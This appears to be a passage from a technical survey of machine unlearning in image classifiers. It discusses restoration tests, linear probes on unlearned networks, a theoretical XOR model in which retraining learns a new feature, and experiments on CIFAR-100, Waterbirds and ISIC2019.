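Lu and Ji also used ART's directions to correct a network. They retrained only the last layer of an A-NegGrad+ network, using both ordinary and amplified activations. On SpuCoDogs, ordinary worst-group accuracy rose from 70.6% to 79.2%, and accuracy under restoration rose from 34.4% to 74.8%. On Waterbirds, ordinary accuracy rose from 38.9% to 52.8%.

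Retraining was less successful on CelebA. Accuracy under restoration rose from 46.1% to 71.1%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 81.8% to 50.6%. The retrained layer had apparently adapted to exaggerated activations at the expense of normal ones. As with DFR, the shortcut remains just as readable in the frozen layers.

### The timestamp on skin lesions

The three main datasets have shortcuts that vary from image to image. Lu and Ji also tested ART on a more uniform shortcut, the date stamp they added more often to melanomas than to other skin lesions in ISIC2019. ART estimated a separate date-stamp direction within each type of lesion.

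In this paired test, worst-group accuracy was the lowest accuracy across all combinations of lesion type and stamp. The shortcut rate was the share of stamped images of non-melanoma lesions that the classifier labelled as melanoma.

Balanced retraining was again largely stable. Under restoration, DFR lost 31.8 points of worst-group accuracy and A-SSD lost 17.9. With GroupDRO and A-NegGrad+, restoration mainly increased the number of other lesions classified as melanoma. A-SCRUB and A-SalUn showed smaller increases in the same error.

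If a uniform feature were easier to remove permanently, restoration should have had less effect here than on the natural photographs. A-SSD's result fits that prediction, since it lost fewer points here than on the other datasets, where it lost 20.1, 47.8 and 21.0. DFR's result contradicts it, since DFR lost only 9.2, 24.5 and 11.4 points on those datasets.

The experiments differ too much to attribute either result to the uniformity of the stamp. ISIC2019 has eight types of lesion, some of them rare, so its worst group is the worst of 16, compared with four in Waterbirds. The stamp is also artificial and indicates a single class, while the landscape in Waterbirds carries information about both classes.

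ART may also be better at restoring uniform features. If a stamp always shifts the activations in the same way, a single direction captures the whole shift. The average direction captures only a third of the squared shift in the earlier example, where the feature shifts the activations along one of three perpendicular axes. If landscapes behave like that, ART amplifies only part of their effect, and a small loss could mean the test missed the shortcut. A fair comparison would insert a fixed stamp and a variable one into the same photographs at the same rate, and report how much of each shift the estimated direction captures.

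### Information that survives class unlearning

Research on unlearning whole classes has found a similar gap between what a network outputs and what its activations contain. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained linear probes on the activations of unlearned networks. After SalUn removed a CIFAR-10 class, the network's own accuracy on that class was 0%, but the probe recognised 92.57% of its images, compared with 94.02% for the original network.

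Much of this information does not come from training on the class. For a network retrained without the class, the figure was still 77.35%, because features learned from other animals and vehicles also help to distinguish the missing class. On CIFAR-100, the forgotten class was easier to read from the retrained network's activations than from SalUn's (85.2% compared with 77.8%). Being able to read a class from a network's activations therefore does not prove that unlearning failed. The same applies to landscapes, which Darbinyan and colleagues could read from networks that had never trained on Waterbirds.

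Gao and colleagues also applied SalUn to the last layer alone. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to zero, while accuracy on the others stayed at 93.38%. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* partly explains this by finding that about 92% of the squared gradient for forgetting a CIFAR-10 class already lies in the network's late layers. Even when the changes were forced into earlier layers, a linear classifier could still separate the forgotten class.

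*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) reports a much lower probe accuracy for SalUn on the CIFAR-10 aeroplane class, 16.35%, and 10.15% for its own method. Such a large difference for the same method and dataset suggests that the results depend heavily on the settings of the unlearning or the probe.

Comparisons with retrained networks are more informative than raw probe scores. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) removed 100 ImageNet classes and found that the activations of every unlearned network were still closer to the original network's than to the retrained network's. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used ten retrained networks to measure how much they differ from one another by chance. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, another retrained network averaged 0.80 on the forgotten class, compared with 0.60 for SSD and 0.52 for SCRUB.

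In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose parts belong to different organisations. Probes recovered a forgotten class up to 15.4 points more accurately than after retraining, but did no better than chance at detecting individually forgotten images. Images in a class share features that a probe can learn, while randomly selected images do not.

The closest relative of ART is a restoration test by Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*. They identified features that respond to a particular class in the middle layers of a vision transformer, and changed each feature's value in the unlearned network to

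$$\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,(h_j^{\text{orig}} - h_j^{\text{unl}}).$$

Here "orig" marks the original network and α is 10. Most of the 12 tested methods failed. With SalUn, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class rose from 0% to between 63% and 96%, depending on the layer. Retraining a pretrained network without the class did no better, as accuracy returned to between 96% and nearly 100%. Accuracy stayed at 0% throughout only with a method that resets whole layers.

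Jang and colleagues attribute the result for retraining to features that survive from pretraining. But their test inserts values that are based on the original network's and overshoot them. If a feature has the value 1 after unlearning and 2 in the original, the test sets it to 11. Some of the restored accuracy may come from these inserted values rather than from anything the unlearned network kept. ART amplifies only what the tested network computes, which may be one reason balanced retraining withstood it.

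## When deleting data requires the model to learn a new feature

Balanced retraining withstood Lu and Ji's restoration test better than the adapted unlearning methods. Approximate unlearning methods usually try to match a retrained network by removing something from the original one. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026), Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich argue that removal is not always enough, because retraining on the remaining data can produce a feature the original network never had.

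### A stamp and two animals

Suppose every photograph in a training set has a stamp whose colour gives the label. Each photograph also shows two animals, and the core feature is whether they face the same way. Neither animal's direction predicts the label by itself. In 95% of the photographs, animals facing the same way indicate the first class. In the other 5%, the animals are much larger, and facing the same way indicates the second class.

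The proof by Dolgova and colleagues uses a numerical version of this dataset. The core feature is an XOR ("exclusive or"), which depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. The label y is 1 or −1, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random signs, ε is the forget set's share of the data, and c sets the strength of the shortcut.

| | Share of the data | Shortcut input s | Core inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
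| Retain set | 1 − ε | cy | √ε · (z₁, z₂) | y = z₁z₂ |
| Forget set | ε | cy | √(1 − ε) · (z₁, z₂) | y = −z₁z₂ |

At ε = 0.05, the core inputs are ±0.22 in the retain set and ±0.97 in the forget set. Their product is therefore 19 times as large in the forget set, which has 1/19 as many examples as the retain set.

The network computes

$$f = as + \tfrac{1}{2}(u\cdot\tilde z)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(v\cdot\tilde z)^2,$$

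where $\tilde z$ is the pair of core inputs and training sets the weights a, u and v. The first term can use only the shortcut. The two squares together can represent the XOR feature, because (p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq. Training starts with a = 0 and u = v = (δ, 0), where δ is small, so the squares cancel at first.

### Why retraining switches to the XOR feature

Whether u and v move apart depends on the average of the label times the product of the core inputs. With all the data, this average is

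$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon - \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon) = 0.$$

The many weak examples and the few strong ones cancel exactly, so the vectors u and v stay equal and the network learns only the shortcut. Deleting the forget set changes the average to ε, so u and v separate and the network starts to learn the XOR feature.

Dolgova and colleagues track retraining with a quantity G that grows as training goes on. The shortcut and the XOR feature add the following amounts to the score for the correct label:

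$$\frac{c^2}{\varepsilon}\,G \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon\,\delta^2\sinh(2G).$$

The second amount grows exponentially in G, so it eventually overtakes the first. Here, a feature's strength means the variance it contributes to the activations before the last layer. Under retraining, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the XOR feature's strength tends to zero. The network still uses the shortcut, though, and the shortcut's weight keeps growing, but more slowly.

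Unlike the forget sets in most of the earlier experiments, the deleted examples in this proof contradict the core feature, as mislabeled photographs do, and carry the shortcut no more often than the other examples. Deleting them makes the core feature useful again.

### Random labels and gradient ascent on the same data

One unlearning method gives each forget-set example a random label. The loss on such an example is lowest when the network's score is zero. In the original network, the shortcut adds ac to the correct label's score. The XOR feature points the other way on these examples, so the method weakens the shortcut and builds up the XOR feature until

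$$ac = (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2\sinh(2G).$$

The strengths of the two features are $a^2c^2$ and $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^4\sinh^2(2G)$, so their ratio tends to

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{shortcut}}}{\lambda_{\text{XOR}}} \to \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.05, the ratio is 9.5. The method learns just enough of the missing feature to cancel the shortcut on the forget set. On the retained examples, where the core inputs are smaller, the shortcut still adds 19 times as much to the score as the XOR feature does. Reversing the shortcut in a retained example would make the network misclassify it. Training on the retain set at the same time gives the same ratio.

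Raising the loss on the forget set weakens the shortcut and strengthens the XOR feature, so gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance. But it starts very slowly, because the original network classifies the forget set correctly with a large margin m, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). For example, if c = 1, training takes about 22,000 units of time (steps multiplied by the learning rate) to raise the margin to 10. If the XOR feature is still negligible at that point, gradient ascent takes about 14,000 units to lower the margin to 9.

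Dolgova and colleagues prove that, after long training, the time needed for gradient ascent can come arbitrarily close to the time needed for retraining if δ is small enough or c is large enough. The comparison assumes a fixed learning rate, so rescaling the small gradients might avoid much of the delay. It also measures time rather than computation, and at ε = 0.05 a pass over the forget set processes a nineteenth as many examples as a pass over the retain set.

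### How long the switch takes

The result for retraining describes the limit of infinite training, and the switch can take far longer than any real training run. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and c = 1, the formulas in the proof imply that the two features reach equal strength only after about 10⁵⁶ units of time. By then, the shortcut has made the margin so large that the gradient has almost vanished. With c = 0.1, the switch takes about 140 units, but the forget-set inputs are about four times as large overall as the retained ones, so they are no longer ordinary examples.

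In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse training for a limited time. They train both layers of a two-layer network with minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on examples with d inputs, each 1 or −1. The label is the XOR of two inputs, a third input agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

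If λ is much smaller than 1/log d, accuracy provably tends to 100% on aligned examples and to 0% on conflicting ones as d grows. This happens even when there is enough data and training time to learn the XOR feature in the absence of the shortcut. The shortcut grows exponentially at first. Once the network classifies the aligned examples with a large margin, their gradients become tiny and the XOR feature hardly grows.

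The two proofs are compatible because large margins slow the learning of the XOR feature in both. But in the example with c = 1, a network retrained for any realistic time would still rely on the shortcut, so matching it would not require learning much of the new feature.

The co-occurrence rate affects how long the core feature takes to catch up. For a simplified network with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the time at which it becomes as large as the shortcut:

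$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where $w_0$ is the core feature's initial size. With $w_0$ = 0.01, this gives about 18 units of time when the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples, 59 at 99% and 404 at 99.9%. So a network with a very common shortcut is more likely to lack the core feature when training stops.

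In simulations with more conflicting examples, full networks learned the XOR feature but also kept the shortcut, with different neurons specialising in each. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had reported the same division and found that retraining the last layer works by reducing the network's reliance on the shortcut neurons. This requires the network to already have neurons that have learned the core feature.

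### Same outputs, different features

An unlearned network could give the same answers as a retrained one while using different features. Dolgova and colleagues show that this agreement can break when someone continues training only the last layer. Let φ(x) be the activations that feed this layer. One gradient step on image i changes the scores for image j by

$$-\eta\, g_i\,\left(\varphi(x_i)\cdot\varphi(x_j)\right),$$

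where η is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. If the two networks agree at first, they have the same $g_i$. They still agree after a step on any of the images only if these products of activations also match.

Two networks that give an image the same score can give it different scores after one training step, just because their activations differ in scale. Suppose one network has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, while the other has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1, so both give a score of 2. If $\eta g_i$ is −0.1, one step on the same image raises the first score to 2.1 and the second to 2.4.

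To find out which features an unlearned network lacks, the researchers train 20 networks of each kind from different random seeds. They use principal component analysis to find the main patterns in each network's activations over a shared set of images, and group similar patterns from different networks into features. For each feature t of a reference set R, with average strength $w_t$, they find the most similar pattern in the evaluated set M. If its correlation is $\rho_t$, the *feature discrepancy* is

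$$D(R,M)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2 d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}, \qquad d_t=\sqrt{1-\min(1,\rho_t/\gamma)^2},$$

where γ is the correlation that counts as a full match. Suppose the reference has two features with strengths 4 and 3. If the first has a full match and the best correlation for the second is 60% of γ, the penalties are 0 and 0.8, and the discrepancy is 0.48.

When the retrained networks are the reference, D measures which of their features the unlearned networks lack. If we swap R and M, D measures which features the unlearned networks have that retraining would not produce.

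This measure doesn't account for the strength of matched features. In the artificial dataset, retraining and random labels end with the same features, so their discrepancy would be zero even though the strengths are very different. The measure would therefore fail to detect the failure that the proof describes. Dolgova and colleagues compare strengths separately and find that several methods considerably change the strengths of the original network's main features.

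### Eight methods on CIFAR-100

The main experiment used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses, and the researchers deleted one class from each, which removed 20% of the training data. They then applied eight unlearning methods, including SalUn and NegGrad+.

To test how useful the features were for another task, they froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognise the flower species in Flowers-102. The table gives the discrepancy on the flower photographs, the accuracy on flowers, and the accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-100 images with the original last layer.

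| Network | Missing features | Flowers-102 (%) | Deleted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29 | 0.0 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71 | – |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69 | 100.0 |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.61 | 2.8 |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.49 | 0.0 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.62 | 0.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44 | 0.0 |
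| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00 | 2.1 |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46 | 0.4 |

Networks that lacked more of the retrained features generally did worse on flowers, with NegGrad+ as the main exception. Influence unlearning did best of the eight, but it had not forgotten anything.

These results support the claim that standard tests can miss important differences, but they are weaker evidence that unlearning requires new features. The original network did almost as well on flowers as the retrained one, so it already had nearly all the features this task needed. The other seven methods seem to have damaged useful features. The learning rate may be one reason, since the researchers tried rates of 0.0001 and above for these methods but used 0.00005 for the original training and retraining.

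A score of zero on the deleted classes is also easy to obtain. Every network, including the one from influence unlearning, scored 0% with a new last layer trained only on the retain set, because that layer had no examples of the deleted classes and never learned to predict them.

### Relearning and transplanted features

Dolgova and colleagues next trained new last layers on the retain set and half of the deleted images, and tested them on all the deleted images. An unlearned network should relearn these classes about as well as a retrained one. Unlearned networks with greater feature mismatch generally had accuracy further from the retrained network's. Representation unlearning came closest to retraining on the usual accuracy measures, but had the largest feature mismatch on the deleted images and one of the largest accuracy gaps after relearning.

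To test whether the mismatch caused the gaps, the researchers edited the activations directly. They removed patterns that the retrained networks lacked and added the missing patterns by copying their values from a retrained network. With SalUn, adding the missing patterns recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a dataset of pet breeds, while adding random patterns did not. For relearning, making both changes brought SalUn much closer to retraining. Removing the same patterns and adding random ones also helped, but less.

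This is better evidence than a correlation, though the random control is weak. The copied patterns come from a network that already classifies flowers well, so they would probably help even if the measure of missing features were poor. A stronger control would copy features from the retrained network that were *not* missing.

A network can sometimes relearn deleted images without training on them again. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (*From Dormant to Deleted*, 2025) unlearned 500 atypical aeroplane images from a network trained on CIFAR-10. With several methods, including SCRUB, accuracy on these images fell to around 50%, close to that of a network retrained without them. Further training on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%.

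The effect occurred only with atypical images. A network retrained without the typical aeroplanes still classifies them correctly, so accuracy on them could not show whether unlearning had failed. Images that share a stamp may be more like the typical ones, because the network can classify them by a common pattern. The result may therefore not apply to shortcuts.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that methods that moved the network's weights further from the original resisted relearning better but had lower test accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, however, some methods moved far from the original network's features without getting close to the retrained network's, so a large change is not necessarily the right one.

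### Deleting blue fish and green flowers

The experiment closest to removing a visual shortcut used a ResNet-56, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. Dolgova and colleagues chose 20 classes from four superclasses. They put aquatic mammals and fish in a marine group, and trees and flowers in a plant group. The surroundings are often blue in marine photographs and green in plant photographs.

They averaged each image's red, green and blue values over a border five pixels wide. Marine images went into the forget set if the blue average exceeded both of the others by more than 10, and plant images if the green average did. This selected 4.64% of the 50,000 training images, or about 23% of the images in the 20 classes. The images are 32 pixels wide, so the border covers more than half of each one and may include part of the fish or flower.

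The overall pattern matched the main experiment. Methods with similar results on standard tests produced networks with different features, and networks with larger feature mismatches differed more from retrained networks after further training. Editing the activations of SalUn networks again made them behave more like retrained networks, both in relearning and on the new tasks.

However, the experiment does not show whether any network stopped using the colour. The discrepancy covers all the network's main features, and the researchers did not run a paired test that changed a fish's surroundings from blue to green. The shortcut was also weak by design, because blue surroundings can suggest that an animal is marine but not which of the ten marine classes it belongs to.

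Retraining may not be a good standard here either. Deletion removed the clearly blue marine images but left blue images in other classes, such as "sea" and "cloud". In the remaining data, a strongly blue border is therefore evidence against every marine class, and a retrained network could learn that such an image is not a fish. The original network lacked this association, and someone trying to remove the colour shortcut would not want it. Deleting all the aligned images from Waterbirds would cause a similar reversal.

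Retrained ResNet-56 networks also differed considerably from one another. On one similarity measure, AMUN was as close to a retrained network as another retrained network was, or slightly closer. Yong and colleagues compare networks with a group of retrained ones and also check whether the changes from the original network match those that retraining produces.

### How often real networks lack the core feature

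The theory depends on the original network having learned nothing of the core feature. In the artificial dataset, this requires the retained and deleted examples to have exactly cancelling effects on training. If the deleted examples had a slightly weaker effect, a network trained on all the data would also begin to learn the XOR feature, though perhaps very slowly. Exact cancellation is unlikely with real photographs, especially when only a small share of them are deleted.

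Networks trained on real photographs often learn core features alongside a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained some networks on ordinary Waterbirds images and others on the same birds with the backgrounds removed. Both groups recognised birds without backgrounds about equally well. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks with better ordinary accuracy on natural datasets also had better worst-group accuracy after DFR, which suggests they had learned the core features better. It also attributes most of GroupDRO's improvement to a better last layer rather than better core features.

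*Freeze then Train* (2022) argues, however, that ordinary training learns core features well only if they are much less noisy than the shortcut, meaning that they predict the label with fewer errors. The artificial dataset is an extreme case, since its core feature predicts the wrong label in the forget set while the shortcut is always right. How hard the core feature is to learn can also matter, as it did for the cars and trucks in Dominoes.

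Before choosing a method for the 1,000 stamped cows, a developer could test whether the network already has features that identify cows by fitting a new last layer on a small set of photographs without the stamp. If the new layer recognises cows, reweighting the network's existing features may be enough. If it does not, and the set is large enough for a fair test, the network probably needs further training on unstamped cows, because suppressing the stamp would not give it a way to recognise them.
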